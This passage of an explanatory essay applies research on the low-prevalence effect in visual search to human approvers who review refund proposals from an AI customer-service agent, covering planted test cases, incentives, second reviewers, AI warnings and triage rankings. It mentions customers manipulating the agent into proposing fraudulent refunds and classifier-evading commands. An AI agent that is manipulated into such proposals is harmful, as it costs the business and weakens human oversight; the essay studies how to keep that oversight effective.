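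A planted refund request could be just as easy to recognise. If every test uses a day-old customer account or an order with no delivery record, approvers may learn to spot the tests rather than fraud. Suppose that 14 of the 40 planted cases look fake and the approvers catch all 14. The 12 misses then all come from the other 26 cases, so the miss rate for those is 46%, compared with 30% across all 40. If real bad requests are as hard to spot as those 26, the company has underestimated its losses by about a third.

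Copies of past frauds, with new names, dates and order numbers, would probably be more realistic than invented cases. Frauds that approvers stopped are likely to be easier to spot than those they approved, so a company could use some of each, as the mammography study did with cancers. It would still have no examples of frauds that nobody discovered.

The company should track how often approvers miss each planted case. Riz à Porta and colleagues did this for images of weapons, dividing the number of times screeners missed each image over a year by the number of times it appeared. If approvers always catch a particular case, they may have learned to recognise it, so someone should check it for giveaways. If the company dropped a case just because it was easy, the next set would be harder and the approvers would appear to get worse.

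### A mixture of frauds

The results with Ts and Os suggest that a company should plant examples of every kind of fraud it wants approvers to find. The 2007 study by Wolfe and his colleagues also supports this. When people were looking for any tool, they found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared on 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%. So planting many requests that are simply past the return deadline would probably do little to help approvers notice a manipulated agent.

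Planted cases do not have to be copies of the real ones. In the baggage experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts were different from those in the rest of the search, and detection still improved. Becker and colleagues think varied examples might make people look for a whole category, such as weapons, but nobody has established how far this works. A company could test it by planting fake photographs of broken lamps and checking whether approvers also catch more fake photographs of torn sheets.

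A mix of planted requests that works well for training approvers may give a misleading miss rate. In the refund-file example, manipulated agents account for only 2 of the 20 bad requests. If the company plants equal numbers of fake damage, false non-delivery and manipulation cases, and approvers miss 20%, 60% and 92% of them respectively, the average miss rate is 57%. Weighting the three rates by how common each kind is in the real queue gives 39%. The company therefore has to track a separate miss rate for each kind, and 40 planted cases would include only about 13 of each.

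### No payout, and no secret

Approving a planted request must not trigger a real payment, so the company has to mark the request as a test somewhere that the payment system can read and the approver can't see. Directing the refund to a company account would add protection in case the marker fails. The company should also keep planted requests out of its fraud statistics and any data it uses to improve the agent, and make sure they don't trigger customer emails.

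Manipulated requests need extra preparation, because if the live agent resists a tester's manipulation, no bad proposal reaches the approver. The company can instead plant a saved conversation in which the manipulation worked, together with the proposal that followed. If the approver refuses or escalates any planted request, a message should immediately identify it as a test so that nobody investigates an invented customer.

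The company can tell approvers that it plants cases, roughly how many there are and how it uses the scores, without revealing which ones they are. Planted cases should count towards any hourly target, since they take as long to read as real ones. If the scores affect pay or jobs, the company also has to count wrongful refusals. Otherwise, approvers could most easily raise their scores by refusing anything that might be a test.

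## Changing the review and the mix of requests

Planted cases increase the share of bad requests an approver sees. A company can also change how approvers read each request, who reads it, or which requests reach a person. In laboratory studies, most attempts to change how people search have failed, and software warnings have helped mainly when they were correct. Changing which requests reach the approver looks more promising, although for refunds the argument is based on arithmetic.

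### Making people look longer

If approvers miss bad requests because they stop reading early, making them take more time may not help, since they can wait without reading further. In their 2007 baggage study, Wolfe and his colleagues told people to slow down when they answered too fast. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, made people wait a minimum time before answering. In both studies, people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

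In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) divided the search into smaller parts. People looked for a T among Ls, and half of the letters appeared a second before the rest. In one experiment the halves were the left and right sides of the screen, and in another they were mixed together. Neither version helped people find more of the rare targets.

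Other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. Becker and colleagues report that this feedback neither made people search more thoroughly nor reduced the low-prevalence effect. They also describe an experiment in which filming people improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged. A company might still value that result, because it wants fewer misses. But nobody knows whether the benefit would last once approvers got used to the camera.

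Keeping the "approve" button on a refund card inactive for ten seconds would be a forced delay, and these results give little reason to expect much from it. Requiring approvers to open every tab is different because it puts the evidence on the screen, whereas people who got feedback from the eye tracker could ignore it and answer anyway. In the earlier refund example, the approver recognised 80% of bad requests once the right tab was open, so opening every tab would cut misses from about 8 in 20 bad requests to 4. That assumes approvers read tabs they are forced to open as carefully as tabs they choose to open, which seems optimistic.

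### Rewards for rare catches

Offering larger rewards for rare targets can reduce how often people miss them. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for any of three targets under a time limit and earned points towards a £25 lottery. One group of 36 earned more points for rarer targets, and another group earned the same for each. People found rare targets faster and missed fewer of them when those targets earned more points, but prevalence still influenced their search more than reward did.

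Earlier results conflict. *Homo economicus in visual search* (Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona) found that paying people more for finding rare targets restored detection, but two later studies found that it did not. The size of the reward may matter, and a few extra lottery entries are a weak incentive.

A shop could copy the unequal scheme by paying a larger bonus for catching a manipulated agent than for catching a fake photograph. It would also have to deduct something for each honest customer stopped. Since many real misses are never discovered, it could pay reliably only for planted cases.

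### Choosing approvers by ability

Some people are much better than others at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite an experiment on 40 people in which three found none of them and eight found all of them. In their own study, 141 students searched for a T among similar shapes at 10% and 50% prevalence, then took tests of memory, attention and personality.

The best predictor of a person's score at low prevalence (their detection rate minus their false-alarm rate) was their score on the same search at 50% prevalence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.67, so one accounts for about 45% of the variation in the other. Visual memory, sustained attention and control of attention each had a correlation of just under 0.3 with the low-prevalence score, so each accounted for about 8% of its variation. Five measures together, including introversion, accounted for just over half of the variation.

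This makes it practical to select reviewers with a test. Testing an applicant at 2% prevalence would take thousands of requests, but the students' test at 50% prevalence had only 54 displays after practice. A shop could give applicants about 50 past requests, half of them bad, and count both the bad requests they approve and the good ones they reject.

The students who scored higher at low prevalence also tended to take longer to answer "absent" (a correlation of 0.79). A company that selected careful readers and then held them to a strict hourly target would lose much of the benefit. Selection also would not remove the low-prevalence effect, since even good searchers can miss more when targets are rare. In addition, the letter test predicted performance on almost the same letter task, whereas refund approval requires knowledge of policy and the ability to spot deception.

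### A second approver

Researchers disagree about whether a second person reduces the effect, and about what one of the main experiments found. Becker and colleagues cite the 2007 baggage study as evidence that two searchers did not help, while *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) cites it as evidence that they did.

Kunar also summarises a 2021 experiment with mammograms in which pairs missed fewer rare cancers. When two people read the same image together, they were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. When they read it separately, their threshold for reporting a cancer rose less than usual, and the gain was not explained by a better ability to tell the two apart. The difference matters for an approval queue because a lower threshold would bring more false alarms.

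Suppose two approvers with a d′ of 2 read all 1,000 requests separately, and the company stops any request that either of them flags. If each uses a cut-off of about 2.1, slightly stricter than the best one for a single approver, they stop 36 honest customers a day, the same number as one approver would, and miss about 6 bad requests instead of 8. If an average bad refund is $80 and a false alarm costs $8, as in earlier examples, the second approver saves about $210 a day and costs about $145 in wages at $18 an hour.

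The calculation assumes that the two approvers make independent mistakes. If both skip the conversation, both will miss a manipulated agent, and each may read less carefully because the other is also checking. Dividing the checks between them may work better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different kind than when one person looked for every kind. In a refund team, one approver could check delivery records while another read conversations.

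### Picking out the most suspicious item

In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues tested a change of instructions in three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults. They asked people to pick the item in each display that looked most like the target, even if there was no target, rather than to say whether one was present. With ordinary instructions, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Taylor and colleagues detected no effect of prevalence with the new instructions, and people often picked the target when a display contained one.

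The instruction removes the option of answering "nothing here", so people can't give that answer out of habit or too soon. But they also have to pick a suspect in every harmless display, so an airport that used the instruction would have to open every bag.

In *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a yes-or-no question. People clicked on the shape most like a T and then said whether it really was one. When true Ts were rare, people were less likely to accept the one they had picked. In a similar test with videos of road traffic, people were equally good at clicking on the most hazardous place whether hazards were rare or common, but when hazards were rare, they were less likely to say that a driver would need to respond. The new instruction could help people find the target, but they still demanded more evidence before accepting it when targets were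 rare.

A refund version might ask the approver to click on the most suspicious detail in the file before choosing "approve" or "refuse". This could help an approver who would otherwise not look for any. But even an honest file has a most suspicious detail, such as a blurred photograph, so the approver still has to decide whether it is suspicious enough, which is the step where the low-prevalence effect returned. The method would also fail when no detail is wrong by itself, as when a file about a green lamp contains a photograph of a blue one.

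A shop could avoid the yes-or-no question by having approvers send the most suspicious request in each batch of 50 for investigation. That would stop 20 requests a day however rare fraud became. With a d′ of 2 and bad requests scattered at random, about 7 of the 20 would be bad. The approver would miss 13 bad requests a day, compared with 8 using the best cut-off, partly because some batches contain two or three bad requests and others contain none. Comparing 50 whole files would also be much harder than comparing letters on one screen.

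### Warnings from an AI system

Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. A refund system could likewise highlight a possible watermark or put a risk warning on the card. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested how people use such marks when targets are rare.

Researchers edited a cancer into real mammograms and trained 24 people with no medical background to find it. Each person saw 5,000 images at 2% prevalence and 200 at 50%. On some images, a red box marked a suspicious area. The participants knew that the box would usually be right but could be in the wrong place or missing.

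| Red box | Share of cancers | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Around the cancer** | 60% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| **Somewhere else** | 20% | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| **No box** | 20% | 1.7% | 25.8% |

In a separate experiment without boxes, another 24 people missed 10.2% of the cancers at 2% prevalence. With boxes, the miss rates in the table average 11.5% at that prevalence, weighted by how often each kind of box appeared. On these figures, the boxes made no clear difference to the overall miss rate and only changed which cancers people missed. The comparison is rough because the two groups did sessions of different lengths.

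Kunar and colleagues attribute the misses to over-reliance on the software, but the low-prevalence effect may also explain some of them. In the 2% condition, 6.4% of the images with a box contained a cancer, compared with only about 0.5% of those without one. A missing box was therefore good evidence that an image was harmless, so it was reasonable for people to look less carefully at those images. A risk warning would similarly split a refund queue into two streams, one with a higher rate of fraud than before and one with a much lower rate. Approvers would probably miss more of the fraud in the second stream.

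False alarms became a problem when people had to look for several kinds of mass. At 2% prevalence, they wrongly reported a mass on 47% of healthy images with a box and 32% of those without one. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* raises the possibility that false marks may also do harm by making people end a search early.

### When to show the warning, and what it should say

Kunar's 2022 experiments tested when to show the software's marks, using mammograms at 10% prevalence. When people could choose whether to see the marks after giving a first answer, they did so on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared from the start (32% versus 26%) but had fewer false alarms (17% versus 30%).

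In Kunar's second experiment, 20 people gave a first answer for every image and then saw the marks. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks were there from the start, with no reliable change in false alarms. Most of the improvement came from images with the mark in the wrong place. When the mark was in the right place, people who had already answered missed more cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. They also spent only about half a second on the second look.

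Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with written verdicts beside the image, which are closer to what a refund card would show. The verdicts were right two-thirds of the time. The 152 participants worked in four groups. Some groups saw a message only when the software flagged a possible cancer. Others saw one on every image, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when it flagged none. People relied too heavily on the software either way, but more so when every image carried a verdict. The group that saw either "Cancer Present" or no message missed the fewest cancers overall.

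Most approval cards resemble the worse arrangement, because every card arrives with the agent's proposal to pay. Approvers may read that proposal much as they would read "no fraud found". A company could hide the proposal until the approver has recorded a first decision, and add a warning only when a separate check finds something suspicious. Approvers would then need an extra click on all 1,000 requests, and those in a hurry might answer carelessly the first time and wait for the software.

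Telling approvers that the software makes mistakes may also help. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, in which people relied on the marks less when they heard that the system was less accurate.

### A filter that blocks most of the fraud

If an AI filter blocks 16 of the 20 bad requests and no honest customers, the approver sees 4 bad requests among 984, or 0.4%. Even an approver who missed all 4 would let through half as many bad requests as the best approver without a filter, who misses 8 of 20.

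The filter is clearly worth having, but the review after it now adds little. With a d′ of 2 and a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off rises to about 2.6. The approver then misses 3 of the 4 remaining bad requests and stops about 5 honest customers. Compared with paying all 984 requests without reading them, the review prevents about $50 of harm a day and costs about $143 in wages. Before the filter, the same work prevented about $650 of harm a day.

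Even that probably overstates how well the approver does. The bad requests that pass a filter tend to be harder to spot, as with the dangerous commands that got past Anthropic's classifier. People also let more fraudulent emails succeed when attacks were rare. If the company still reports that a person approves every refund, customers and managers may think the review provides much more protection than it does.

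The assumption that the filter never blocks an honest customer matters just as much. If nobody reads the remaining requests, the 4 missed ones cause 40 units of harm, compared with 119 when a good approver reads everything. The filter alone therefore does less harm only if it wrongly blocks fewer than about 79 honest customers a day, or 8% of them. The limit would be lower if an automatic refusal did more harm than a mistaken question from a person, which seems likely when a customer can't get anyone to look at a photograph of a broken lamp.

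### A ranking that sends fewer requests to people

The company could instead use the AI system to choose which requests people read. Suppose the system ranks the 1,000 requests by how suspicious they look, and the top 100 include 16 of the 20 bad ones. The company then pays the other 900 without review, including the 4 remaining bad ones.

The approver now works at 16% prevalence instead of 2%. If the approver misses 20% of the 16 bad requests, about 3 get through. With the 4 bad ones that nobody read, the total is about 7. That is slightly fewer than the 8 missed by an approver who reads everything, and it takes a tenth of the reviews.

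The 20% miss rate is an assumption, but a cautious one according to the formula. An approver with a d′ of 2, using the best cut-off at 16% prevalence, would miss only 9% of bad requests and stop 21 of the 84 honest customers in the group. An approver with the same d′ who missed 20% would stop about 10. The ranking needs a d′ of about 2.2, so it only has to be slightly better than the approver at telling bad requests from honest ones.

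The table compares a review of the whole queue with three uses of the same ranking. The figures assume the best cut-off where the approver reads all 1,000 requests or the 900 that the AI did not block.

| Arrangement | Bad requests paid | Honest customers stopped | Requests read | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Approver reads everything** | 8 | 36 | 1,000 | 119 |
| **AI blocks the top 100, nobody reads the rest** | 4 | 84 | 0 | 124 |
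| **AI blocks the top 100, approver reads the rest** | 3 | 89 | 900 | 117 |
| **Approver reads the top 100, AI passes the rest** | 7 | 10 | 100 | 82 |

The approver does far more good reading the top 100 requests than the other 900, and most of that good goes to honest customers. Compared with blocking the top 100 outright, reviewing them lets 3 more bad requests through but spares about 74 honest people a wrongful refusal, and it takes about 48 minutes. The company could also use the saved time to have the approver read each request more carefully. An eight-hour day allows nearly five minutes for each of the 100, enough to open every tab.

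The calculation's weakest assumption is that the approver judges the top 100 as well as any other requests. The honest customers in that group are there because they look suspicious. If the approver relies on the same evidence as the AI system, such as the age of the account, these customers will be hard to tell from the fraudsters. With a d′ of only 1 in this group, the best approver would stop about 47 honest customers, and total harm would be 107, slightly below the 119 for reading everything.

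A separate queue for high-risk requests is probably better than risk labels in a mixed queue. In a mixed queue, misses may still follow the overall prevalence, as they did with Lau and Huang's colour cues. Approvers who read only the 100 highest-risk requests would see a bad one about once in every six, so they would experience that higher rate themselves.

No approver sees the 900 requests that the company pays automatically. A fraud network that learned how to get a low score could send hundreds of claims without anyone noticing. The company could have someone investigate a random 45 of them each day. At the current rate of 4 bad requests a day, 20 days of checks would include about 4 bad requests, and a sharp rise would show up much sooner. The investigator would face the low-prevalence effect too, so each check should follow a fixed list of steps, including contacting the carrier and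 reading the whole conversation.

### What happened in mammography

Breast screening programmes have begun to test this arrangement. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, an AI system picked out low-risk mammograms that radiologists did not need to read. The trial included 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, and the approach cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 examinations. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists also called back nearly 15% more women for further tests, but the share of those women who had cancer held steady.

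In the trial, radiologists read about a third of the mammograms, so roughly 2% of those they read led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% under ordinary reading. They found more cancers while reading far fewer images, which is consistent with people missing less when prevalence is higher. But the radiologists also had AI support, so the trial can't separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of that support.

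Other trials have been less striking. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that this kind of sorting left cancer detection almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.02, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.07) and cut the number of women called back by 11%. The researchers in each study had set their system to keep detection at its previous level, so the detection result mostly confirms that they set it correctly. It does not rule out a benefit for the radiologists' own reading.

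When software removes low-scoring cases before human review, the cutoff score determines how much fraud or disease it removes with them. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* reports that one cutoff would have removed 17% of the reading workload and 1% of the cancers, while a higher cutoff would have removed 47% of the workload and 7% of the cancers. A more recent analysis of 99,489 Norwegian examinations, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, found that removing the lowest-scoring 55% would have excluded 2.2% of the cancers detected by screening. This figure doesn't include cancers that the radiologists missed, which the software might have missed too.

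These settings are far more cautious than a ranking that passes 90% of requests, including a fifth of the fraud. If a refund ranking did as well as the Norwegian one, the approver would read about 446 requests a day, of which 4.4% were bad. With a d′ of 2 and the best cut-off, about 6 bad requests would get through and the approver would stop 35 honest customers, for a total harm of about 92. A shop could start with these cautious settings and send fewer requests to people once it had checked what the system was passing.

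### What readers do when prevalence rises

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, looked more directly at how radiologists read mammograms when cancer is more common. They compared original and new readings of mammograms from 758 women screened in Stockholm, half of whom had cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had missed 39% of these cancers and raised false alarms on 2% of the healthy women. When radiologists read the half-and-half mix without AI, they missed 19% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 33% of the healthy women.

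Misses fell a lot, but false alarms rose very sharply. If only the threshold had moved, the same fall in misses should have raised false alarms to about 7%. The radiologists therefore seem to have become worse at telling the two kinds of image apart, or at least less careful with healthy ones, perhaps because nobody would be called back for a needless test. Raising the share of bad requests in a refund queue from 2% to 16% is also a much smaller change than going from under 1% to 50%, so approvers' decisions should change less.

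Six weeks later, the radiologists read the same images with AI support. False alarms fell to 14%, but misses rose to 25%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found that some radiologists dropped correct suspicions when the software wrongly indicated no cancer. A company that sends the top 100 requests to an approver should therefore be careful about showing their scores. A request near the bottom of the hundred might look safe by comparison, although it is still far more likely to be bad than one from the rest of the queue.

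Inexperienced approvers may not respond to a higher share of bad requests as radiologists did to a higher share of abnormal cases. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts showed the usual effect and were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, but novices were more willing when fractures were rare. Prevalence did not affect how well either group could tell broken hips from healthy ones. If new approvers behaved like those novices, moving them from the full queue to the top 100 would make them require more evidence before flagging a request, when they should require less. The company could check this by planting the same few bad requests in both queues and comparing how many the new approvers caught.
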